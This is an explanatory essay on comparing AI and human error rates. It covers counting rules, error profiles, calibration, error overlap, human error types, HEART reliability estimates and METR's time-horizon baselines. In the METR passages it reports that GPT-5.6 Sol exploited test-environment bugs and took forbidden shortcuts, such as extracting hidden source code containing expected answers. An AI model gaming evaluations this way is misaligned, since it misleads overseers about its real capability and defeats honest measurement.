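# Whether AI error rates and human error rates can be compared like for like

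## What an error rate measures

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many of the same jobs, such as reading medical scans, writing software and answering customers' questions. The usual way to compare them is by error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. A radiologist and a program that each misread 4 scans in 100 have the same error rate. They may not be equally good at reading scans, though, because the rate doesn't show which scans each misread or how the mistakes affected patients.

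Comparing AI and human error rates is difficult partly because even human error rates for the same piece of work can vary several-fold with the counting method.

### Errors over opportunities

Nurses' drug rounds are a convenient example because doses are easy to count. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* (Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues, 2012), a pharmacist accompanied 28 nurses in Paris. The denominator was the 1,501 doses that a doctor had ordered or a nurse gave without an order. The pharmacist found at least one error in 415 of them, a rate of 27.6%. But 312 of the errors were timing errors, where the nurse was more than an hour early or late. Without those, 113 faulty doses remain, or 7.5%. Both figures are correct, so a dispensing machine with an error rate of 15% would be much better than these nurses or twice as bad, depending on whether timing errors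 count. *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, a systematic review, reports a similar gap, with a median error rate of 32% with timing errors and 9.7% without them.

An error rate depends on how serious a mistake must be to count. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 scans that trainee radiologists had read overnight. They disagreed with the trainee in some respect on 14.5% of the scans, in a way that would alter the patient's treatment on 5.6%, and in a major way on 1.8%.

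Measuring an AI system's error rate raises the added problem of how to score an answer that is neither right nor wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a human, whereas a test that awards marks only for right answers counts it as a failure. They would also record a failure of reasoning when the system reaches a right answer by an invalid route, which most tests score as a success.

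The rule for scoring attempts can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. On some tasks the model exploited bugs in the test environment or took a forbidden shortcut, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule scores these attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

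An error rate also depends on which cases are tested. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists err on 33% of films when every film contains an abnormality, and on about 4% in ordinary practice, which includes normal films. This gap can arise without any difference in skill. A reader who misses a third of abnormal films and never errs on a normal one will have an error rate of about 4% if one film in eight is abnormal. A program's error rate on abnormal films is therefore not comparable with the 4% figure, which comes from a mix of normal and abnormal films.

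Counting errors also requires deciding what the right answer was. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that surgery or autopsy can sometimes prove a diagnosis, but that reports are not commonly judged this way. More often, a reading counts as an error if it departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers, whose judgments can be inconsistent. Brady cites a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans. They had major disagreements with colleagues' earlier reports on 26% of them, and with their own earlier reports on 32%. Hindsight also affects what reviewers see. Reviewers of old mammograms from women later found to have breast cancer saw signs of it in 41% of cases when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

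*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* explains that radiologists distinguish a discrepancy, where two readers differ, from an error, where a reading is wrong by an appropriate reference standard. Many of the human error rates cited in medicine are discrepancy rates. An AI that disagrees with one radiologist on 10% of scans may be wrong on all of those scans or none of them.

Sometimes an error rate cannot be calculated because the denominator is missing. The failures that Pan and colleagues mention include an Air Canada chatbot giving inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Calculating a rate from such incidents requires the exposure, meaning the number of miles, hours or requests over which a failure could have happened, and Pan and colleagues note that operators rarely record it.

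### Comparing like for like

A like-for-like comparison gives people and AI the same cases, information, time and incentives, and uses the same definition of an error for both. Much of this list comes from experimental psychology. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) set it out for machine-learning researchers in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They argued that these researchers had often claimed to beat human performance on weak evidence, in one example using a single human annotator. They ask researchers to give people and AI the same trials, or at least trials with the same main features, and to avoid handicapping the human participants in ways that aren't being studied, such as by tiring them needlessly.

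Each condition can change the result. Brady reports an experiment in which five experienced radiologists read the same kind of plain X-rays with and without the patient's clinical details. Their mean accuracy was 80% with the details and 77% without. In the image-recognition experiments that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) analysed in *Beyond accuracy*, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, so the human figure measures performance at a glance. The people also chose among 16 categories and the neural networks among 1,000, so the researchers had to map the networks' finer categories onto the 16 before they could score both in the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, says that a human baseline (the measured performance of a stated group of people, used as the yardstick for an AI system) can be too low if the participants lack time, tools or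 a reason to try hard.

Meeting all the conditions at once is difficult. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI agents, comes fairly close. Two people attempted each task with the same simulated business user to question, a soft limit of four hours and the same scoring procedure. They could also use an AI coding assistant, so this baseline measures people working with AI. The agent scored below the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, but beating the better attempt is harder than beating a typical one.

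People also disagree about what "the same" should mean. Identical conditions can be unfair, because a format that suits a program may be awkward for a person, and vice versa. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports that the psychologist Chaz Firestone separates performance (the score on the task) from competence (the underlying ability), and argues that differences in how researchers administer a task can make the score a poor guide to the ability. Researchers who want to know whether a network sees as people do have reason to equalise the constraints. But a hospital deciding whether a radiologist or a program should read its scans wants the radiologist's error rate with the patient's history available, at the end of a normal shift, and the program's error rate in whatever form the hospital would run it.

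### Equal rates, different errors

Suppose the comparison is fair and the rates are equal. Ruth and Omar each process 1,000 insurance claims and get 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%.

| | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which claims | All among the 50 handwritten ones | Scattered, with no visible pattern |
| How the errors look | A blank field, or a total that does not add up | A plausible wrong amount |
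| Colleagues | Usually get the same claim right | Use the same faulty software and get the same claims wrong |
| Cost | £10 each, £200 in all | 19 at £10 and one at £50,000 |

These differences make up the error profile, which describes which cases go wrong, how visibly, how severely and together with which other errors, but not how many go wrong. The profile affects which checks work. A supervisor who rechecks Ruth's 50 handwritten claims will find all 20 of her errors, while a recheck of 50 of Omar's claims, picked at random, will find one on average. Asking a colleague for a second opinion works for Ruth's errors but not for Omar's. The two rates are also equal only because few claims are handwritten. Ruth's error rate is 40% on handwritten claims and zero on the rest, so if the office began to receive mostly handwritten claims, her overall rate would rise from 2% to more than 20%.

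In their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and to be accompanied by admissions of ignorance, whereas language models err at seemingly random points and with full confidence. They offer no measurements, and they concede some similarities, such as that people and models are both sensitive to how a question is worded.

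One can measure whether failures are patterned or random, at least for a system that can attempt the same task repeatedly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent several times on each task, calculate the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two scores 1. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on each of the ten scores 0.36. Both have an error rate of 20%, but users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves only with the first agent.

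### Confidence

Errors are easier to tolerate when they come with a warning, usually a low stated confidence. Two properties matter here, and a system can have either without the other.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If Model A answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each and gets 90 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But its user cannot tell from the confidence scores which ten answers are wrong, and so must check all 100 answers or none.

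Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Model B also gets 90 of 100 answers right, with 60% confidence in each right answer and 50% in each wrong one. Its share is therefore 100%, and a user who rechecks every answer below 55% confidence catches all ten errors. But Model B's calibration is very poor. Its answers at 60% confidence are always right and its answers at 50% are always wrong, so its confidence is off by an average of 41 percentage points.

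The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, depends on both properties. Lower is better, and Model A scores 0.09 to Model B's 0.17. Someone with an hour for checking answers should still prefer Model B. Model B's stated confidences are also simple to correct, provided the pattern holds on new questions, whereas adjusting Model A's would not show which ten of its answers are wrong.

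### Error overlap

Whether two judges fail on the same cases takes a little arithmetic, because accurate judges agree a great deal by luck. Geirhos and colleagues adapted a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, for the purpose. For each case one records only whether each judge was right or wrong. The judges agree on a case if both were right or both were wrong, and

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

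If the judges have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and err independently, chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). For two judges who are each right 90% of the time, that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different cases.

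If two judges each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a kappa of 0.5 between their errors means that both are wrong on 55 cases, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent. Anyone using one judge to check the other's work should expect more than half of the errors to get through.

To measure error consistency, both judges must see the same cases, and the cases must be neither so easy that hardly anyone errs nor so hard that everyone guesses. Two judges who give different wrong answers still count as agreeing. Small samples also give wide confidence intervals. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recomputed well-known results with confidence intervals and found that people still resembled one another more than models resembled people, but the intervals for individual models overlapped too much to rank them. A kappa between a person and a model also means little without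 the kappa between two people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models against people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the human–model kappa by the human–human kappa for images of the same difficulty. If the kappa is 0.3 between a model and people and 0.4 between people, the ratio is 0.75.

### Milestones that refer to human performance

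The comparison matters to forecasters because many of their milestones for advanced AI take human performance as the bar. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong records, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, judged by 2025 performance, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if that happens, 2050 as the median year.

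The definition sets a minimum share of tasks and a maximum cost, but no condition on the error profile. One could read such a condition into "outperform", since few employers would say that a worker who does well all year and then deletes the customer database has outperformed other workers, but the definition doesn't state one. It also sets no limit on how often or how badly the system may fail on the remaining tenth of tasks.

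The same survey asked when an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, by METR's measure. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. This milestone measures task length in human working time and allows one failure in five, of any kind. It also depends on METR's rule for disallowed attempts. The choice of rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon more than twentyfold, so it could also affect the year in which a model reaches the milestone.

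## How people make errors

Human errors come in a few recognisable types and become more frequent under known conditions, such as haste and lack of sleep. Hospitals, airlines and power stations have designed their checks around these patterns. The human error rates that researchers compare with AI often come from workplaces that use these checks, so the figures can reflect the checks as well as the people.

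### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual classification, by the British psychologist James Reason, separates errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. A slip is an action that goes visibly wrong, such as putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as sending an email without the attachment. In both cases the person knew what to do. A mistake is a plan that would fail even if the person followed it perfectly, such as taking antibiotics to cure a cold. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), the US Institute of Medicine's report on patient safety, gives medical examples. A doctor who means to write 1 mg and writes 10 mg has made a slip, and a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug after a wrong diagnosis has made a mistake.

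According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, slips and lapses happen in familiar tasks that people can do without concentrating, so even highly trained people make them, and more training won't eliminate them. People tend to make mistakes when a situation is new or they lack training, and they then often apply a rule they remember from a similar situation.

*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an interview study with nurses, has an example of each. An experienced nurse had seen that a patient's prescription had just changed from co-codamol to codeine, but she was busy and gave him co-codamol, which he had been taking since he arrived. A newly qualified nurse misunderstood how many doses of an as-needed medicine a patient could have in a day, because nobody had explained it to her properly.

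The nurses' accounts included 16 slips and lapses and only five mistakes. Mistakes may not be that much rarer, though, because a nurse can only report an error that someone noticed. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and "can pass unnoticed for long periods". A person who slips may notice that the result doesn't match their plan, but when the plan itself is wrong, everything appears to go as expected.

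Reason (1995) argues in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error need different methods of prevention. Training helps with mistakes, while better design helps with slips. For example, *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's workplace safety authority (HSA), suggests standardising controls so that a switch works the same way on every machine.

HSE separates violations, where a person deliberately breaks a rule, from errors. It says violations are rarely malicious and usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. If a person had taken the forbidden shortcuts that GPT-5.6 Sol took in METR's tests, HSE would probably class them as violations, so a human error rate that leaves out violations is not comparable with an AI score that counts such shortcuts as failures.

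In *Human error* (2000), Reason argues that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, and that it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes. If he is right, a measured error profile depends partly on the workplace. The same nurses might have a different profile on a ward with clearer labels and fewer interruptions.

### Long watches and lost sleep

The classic experiment on attention dates from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they started to miss things. Norman Mackworth (1948) described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second, for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the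 double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. Their attention declined much less when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

Most of the decline therefore came early, and the watchers weren't exhausted. Later researchers, who also counted false alarms, found that part of the decline in tasks like this comes from people becoming less willing to report a signal, not less able to see one. (How rare the signals are also matters, which is a separate problem.)

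The effects of sleep loss build up over days. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) allowed healthy adults eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks, and kept another group awake for three nights. They regularly tested how quickly participants pressed a button when a signal appeared, and counted a response slower than half a second as a lapse of attention. Two weeks of six hours or less in bed a night impaired performance as much as one or two nights without sleep. Participants were poor judges of their own impairment, as their ratings of sleepiness rose much less than their lapses did.

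Two hospital trials of shorter shifts for junior doctors had opposite results. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, randomly assigned junior doctors to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to one with shorter shifts. Observers followed them and recorded errors. The doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. But in a larger trial that Landrigan and others published in 2020, in six children's intensive care units, doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without 24-hour shifts and 79 on the one with them.

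The likely explanation is workload. Hospitals in the second trial had fewer doctors on duty at a time under the new schedule, so each doctor looked after more patients, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. Shorter shifts probably reduce errors if nothing else changes, but a hospital that shortens shifts without hiring usually gives each doctor more patients.

### Estimating an error rate with HEART

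Safety engineers often need an error rate for a task that nobody has measured, such as closing the right valve during an emergency. They estimate it using a set of methods called human reliability analysis. One of the simplest is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the engineer Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. Bell and Williams (2016) updated it in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*.

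The analyst first assigns the task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, the chance of error under good conditions. This probability is 0.003 for restoring a system to an earlier state by following a procedure, with some checking.

The analyst then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. The original method has 38, each with a maximum effect, which is the largest factor by which that condition is likely to raise the error rate. Bell and Williams give these values, among others:

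| Condition | Maximum effect |
| --- | --- |
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Working at the worst time of day (about 3 am) instead of the best (about 4 pm) | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 2 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.2 |

Conditions are rarely at their worst, so the analyst judges what share of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the nominal probability by

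(maximum effect − 1) × share + 1

for each condition. If the share is 0, this equals 1 and the condition changes nothing. If the share is 1, it equals the maximum effect.

Suppose a technician is reopening valves after maintenance, using a written procedure. The plant manager wants the job finished by the end of the shift, and the analyst judges that a fifth of the maximum effect of time pressure applies. The multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, which raises the error probability from 0.003 to 0.009. The technician's phone also keeps ringing, and the analyst judges that half the maximum effect of interruption applies. That multiplier is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the estimate becomes 0.009 × 2.5 = 0.0225, or a little over 2 in 100. The analyst caps any result above 1 at 1.

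The weakest step in HEART is judging what share of a condition's effect applies. A second analyst who thought that half the effect of time pressure applied would use a multiplier of 6 and get 0.045, twice the first estimate, for the same technician and valves. Analysts may also count a condition twice if the description of the task type already implies it. HEART also cannot represent dependence between errors, where one error makes the next more likely.

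The evidence for the maximum effects is uneven. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 that met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable error counts. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no new evidence against them. They estimated each maximum from how the data clustered and used expert judgement to deal with outliers.

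A single multiplier also averages over effects on error rates that may differ widely between tasks. In the 2004 intensive care trial, serious errors overall were about a third more frequent on the traditional schedule, but serious diagnostic errors were more than five times as frequent.

Barry Kirwan and colleagues (1997) independently tested HEART and two other methods in *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques*. Thirty practitioners, ten for each method, estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks for which the researchers knew the true values. The estimates correlated with the true values for all three methods, and no method was clearly best. Roughly seven in ten estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for finding the most dangerous step in a procedure, but a task with a true error rate of 1% could get an estimate of 0.1% or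 10%, which is far too imprecise for deciding whether a program with an error rate of 2% is better than a person.

Bell and Williams are more positive. They say validation studies show that HEART's results broadly correlate with known data and that its insights are equivalent to those of more complicated methods. Williams invented HEART, and his company co-funded the update, so Kirwan's test deserves more weight. HSE, which also co-funded the update, says a common pitfall in risk assessment is giving precise probabilities of human failure without documenting the assumptions and data behind them.

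### Experts who disagree

Professionals often reach different answers on the same case, even when they are rested and unhurried. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might typically ask for $16,700.

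The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases. They agreed unanimously on whether to send the defendant to prison in only 3 of the 16. In a fraud case where the average sentence was 8.5 years, one judge chose life in prison.

Neither result is an error rate, because nobody knows the right premium or the right sentence. But when only one answer can be right, disagreement sets a minimum error rate. If two doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question in 30% of cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and average at least 15%. The three radiologists Brady describes had major disagreements with colleagues' earlier reports on 26% of scans. If two reports in major disagreement can't both be right, the average rate of major error across all the scans was at least 13%. It could have been higher, because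 two readers can agree on a wrong answer.

Some of the variation comes from the same person judging differently at different times. Those radiologists disagreed with their own earlier reports even more often than with their colleagues', and *Noise* cites software developers whose time estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average between two days. A human baseline taken from one expert on one day therefore depends partly on chance. Averaging several experts' independent estimates removes much of the noise, but the result is more accurate than the judgment a hospital or insurer normally has for a single case.

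### One person's rate and the system's rate

People have had a long time to devise safeguards against their own errors. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos rotate dealers because they make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards, and accountants use double-entry bookkeeping.

Rotation and shift limits address declining attention and fatigue, while checklists and instrument counts address lapses. A second signature works well against slips, because a second person is unlikely to slip at the same point, but less well against a mistake that both people learned in the same training. Adding people can also increase errors. HEART now allows for a 1.2-fold increase in errors for each person beyond those the task needs, though the evidence is thin. One of the few studies behind the figure found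 that driving-test candidates were 1.29 times as likely to fail when an extra person was present.

Any human error rate is either the raw rate of one person or the rate of a system after its checks, and it isn't always clear which a published figure measures. Trainee radiologists misread 5.6% of overnight scans in ways that would alter treatment. That is a raw rate, which researchers could measure because consultants reviewed the scans afterwards. Prescribing error rates are also raw. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Understanding models of error and how they apply in clinical practice*, errors occur in about 5% of medicines prescribed in UK general practice and 7% of those prescribed in hospitals. Pharmacists help to find and correct these errors, so a smaller share of prescriptions reach patients with mistakes.

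Suppose that hospital doctors make 70 errors in 1,000 prescriptions and the pharmacist catches 80% of them, so 14 reach patients. A program makes only 40 errors in the same 1,000 prescriptions, but they are of kinds the pharmacist isn't used to looking for. She catches 50% of them, so 20 reach patients. The program does more harm than the doctors despite its lower raw error rate. Replacing the doctors would be a good idea only if the pharmacist learned to catch at least 65% of the program's errors, or if someone added a new check for them. The catch rates here are invented, and a hospital would have to measure them.

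Reason's Swiss cheese model treats each safeguard as a slice with holes that open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. In practice, the same conditions often weaken several checks at once, so more errors get through.

Kohn and colleagues describe a case from heart surgery. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three drug pumps, one of them slightly different from the model she had used before. The anaesthetist usually checked the pumps, but he was running late from another operation and only glanced at them. One pump then gave the patient an overdose. The patient recovered, and the hospital could not establish whether the tubing, the settings or the pump itself was at fault. Haste made the anaesthetist more likely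 to make an error himself and less likely to catch other people's.

Kohn and colleagues also cite an analysis of anaesthesia that found human error in 82% of preventable incidents. This figure is not an error rate, because its denominator is incidents rather than operations, although people sometimes use figures of this kind to argue for automation. It also leaves out how often anaesthetists prevent an incident that equipment would have caused.

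Reason regards people's ability to head off trouble in this way as one of a system's most important safeguards. He points to aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants with very few accidents, where staff keep operations safe by adjusting in time to changing events. Successful adjustments rarely attract attention, so few people count them. Replacing a member of such a team with an AI system removes that person's errors, but also the corrections they would have made to errors by colleagues and machines. A comparison of error rates on the person's own tasks leaves out those lost corrections.

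## Which people, under which conditions

Any comparison with human performance depends on which people the testers recruit and what instructions, time limit and incentive they give them. Changing these choices can reverse the result. METR's software tests are a clear example because METR has published much of the detail and an independent analyst has recalculated the results with a stronger human baseline.

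### METR's contractors

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires contractors to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

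METR's contractors are skilled, but they start each task with little context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks their times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job, where they already know the project. Suppose an AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours based on the contractors' times, and a developer who knows the code could finish the same two-hour tasks in 40 minutes. Based on her times, the AI's horizon would be 40 minutes, even though its performance is the same. METR also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

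METR averages the times using the geometric mean, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one contractor takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its times about 25% longer, because a few very slow attempts would count for more.

METR excludes failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. If one contractor finishes a task in two hours, another in eight, and a third gives up after ten, METR takes the geometric mean of the first two times, which is four hours. If the third contractor would have needed at least ten hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three is at least 5.4 hours. METR accepts that counting failures would increase its task lengths, and therefore the AI's horizon, but says it left them out because contractors often failed for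 reasons unrelated to the task.

The remaining times are noisy. In March 2026 METR estimated that 80% of attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than they look, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top. METR's rough correction for this would cut the 12-hour horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

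METR argues that none of this matters much for its main purpose, which is to measure how fast time horizons are growing. The task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors of a factor of two or three barely change the slope of a trend fitted across all of them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025. METR's argument also doesn't extend to predicting when AI will match people, because that date depends on the level of the human baseline as well as on the trend.

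### Where the curves cross

A 50% time horizon is based on a fixed 50% success rate. METR's contractors don't always reach that rate themselves, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. An independent analyst therefore proposed a different measure, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the contractors.

The calculation uses the curve that METR fits to each model's results. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is

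p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the analyst's figures give *h* = 137 minutes and *b* = 0.84, so the model succeeds half the time on tasks of 137 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 26 minutes. For the contractors, *h* is 98 minutes and *b* is 0.56. Their curve starts lower but falls more slowly.

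Let h₁ and b₁ describe the AI, and h₂ and b₂ the people. They are equally likely to succeed when

(t/h₁)^b₁ = (t/h₂)^b₂.

Collecting the powers of *t* on one side gives

t^(b₁ − b₂) = h₁^b₁ / h₂^b₂,

and solving for *t* gives

t = h₁ × (h₁/h₂)^(b₂/(b₁ − b₂)).

For GPT-5 the exponent is 0.56 / 0.28 = 2, so the success curves cross at 137 × (137/98)², or about 268 minutes (269 using the analyst's unrounded figures). GPT-5 was therefore more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. At the crossing point, both succeed about 36% of the time.

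It is fair to criticize forecasts that say AI will reach human level when its 50% or 80% time horizon reaches a month. METR's human contractors would fall far short of that standard themselves, since their curve implies a success rate of about 3% on tasks that take a month.

But this measure becomes unstable when the AI and human curves are almost equally steep, because its exponent divides by the difference in steepness. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, and its curve was only slightly steeper than the contractors'. The exponent was therefore just under 20, compared with 2 for GPT-5, and the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. An exponent of 15 would have put the crossing at about 3 billion minutes. The analyst warned against reading much into the 444 billion figure and said it supports only the claim that Claude had roughly caught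 up with the human baselines METR has.

The human baselines may well be too low, since METR has acknowledged that its contractors did not have strong incentives to succeed. This is a bigger problem for the crossing point than for the time horizon, because METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths, while the human success curve includes them. If a contractor gave up out of boredom, METR's estimate of how long the task takes would not change, but the attempt would count as evidence that people can't do it.

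The analyst tested this by supposing that people with better incentives would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that the contractors' curve implies. The results were very different:

| Model | Crossing point with METR's contractors | Crossing point with the stronger baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 440 minutes | 39.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 35.9 minutes |

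Claude's lead shrank from one that no project could ever test to about half an hour, and Claude fell slightly behind the OpenAI model. However, the stronger baseline is a guess. The analyst kept the human success rate on one-minute tasks the same and flattened the whole curve, which raises human success on not only the longest tasks but also one-hour tasks, from about 57% to about 74%. Better incentives might plausibly have that effect, but nobody has measured it.

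### Objections to the crossing point

A commenter objected that nobody had shown Claude to be a superhuman programmer, so a method that gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes must have the wrong parameters or be wrong altogether. The analyst replied that the result showed only that Claude had caught up with people who had little reason to try hard, not that it was better than well-motivated software engineers. I think the analyst is right, but this also means we can't yet use the measure to date the arrival of human-level AI, since most readers have well-motivated engineers in mind.

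The commenter also suspected that Claude's very large figure came partly from unexpected failures on short tasks. A model that sometimes fails easy tasks gets a flatter curve, which predicts more success on very long tasks. METR found the same effect. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This effect should distort the crossing point more than the horizon, since flattening the AI's curve also brings its steepness closer to that of the human curve. The analyst conceded that Claude was a little less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, but noted that it still beat the contractors there.

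They also disagreed about the trend. The analyst had found that the crossing point was doubling every 1.9 months, against seven months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and that a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fitted better than steady doubling. The commenter replied that the ratio between the two horizons had not risen consistently from model to model before Claude Opus 4.5. The analyst partly agreed. The steepness of the models' curves had risen towards the human level, and this rise was statistically significant for OpenAI's models taken alone, but for all companies together it was significant only when Claude was included. Which kind of curve fitted better also depended on which models were in the sample.

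The analyst's best defence was that the choice of human baseline changes the forecast less than it changes the score. The projected date at which AI would beat people at every task length was early 2026 with METR's contractors as the baseline, and late 2026 with the stronger baseline. That is reassuring only if the trend reaches infinity by a finite date, because with steady doubling there is no date at which AI would beat people at every task length.

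Finally, the commenter asked what it could mean for a person to have a 50% chance of succeeding at a year-long task, and whether someone who failed would still fail if they had ten years. The analyst answered that METR's longer tasks may be harder as well as longer, more like proving a difficult theorem than working through a long list of simple jobs. If so, extra time would not always help. But METR's suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, so both were guessing about year-long ones.

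METR has not adopted the crossing point and still reports 50% and 80% horizons. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It says a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. For example, code that passes an automatic test may still be unusable. In its March analysis, METR listed contractors' failures to finish tasks among the things it had not yet modelled, and called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

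### Reviewers who could stop early

Researchers often compare a new AI system with a human result that someone else measured years earlier for a different reason. METR, by contrast, hired people specifically for its comparison.

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team gave 15 language models papers in which earlier researchers had planted errors, such as a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. The Polish technology site GeekWeek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and that human reviewers of the same papers had found 27%. The weakest model found more than half. *Science* covered the preprint under the headline *AI beats scientists at finding errors in clinical research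 papers*.

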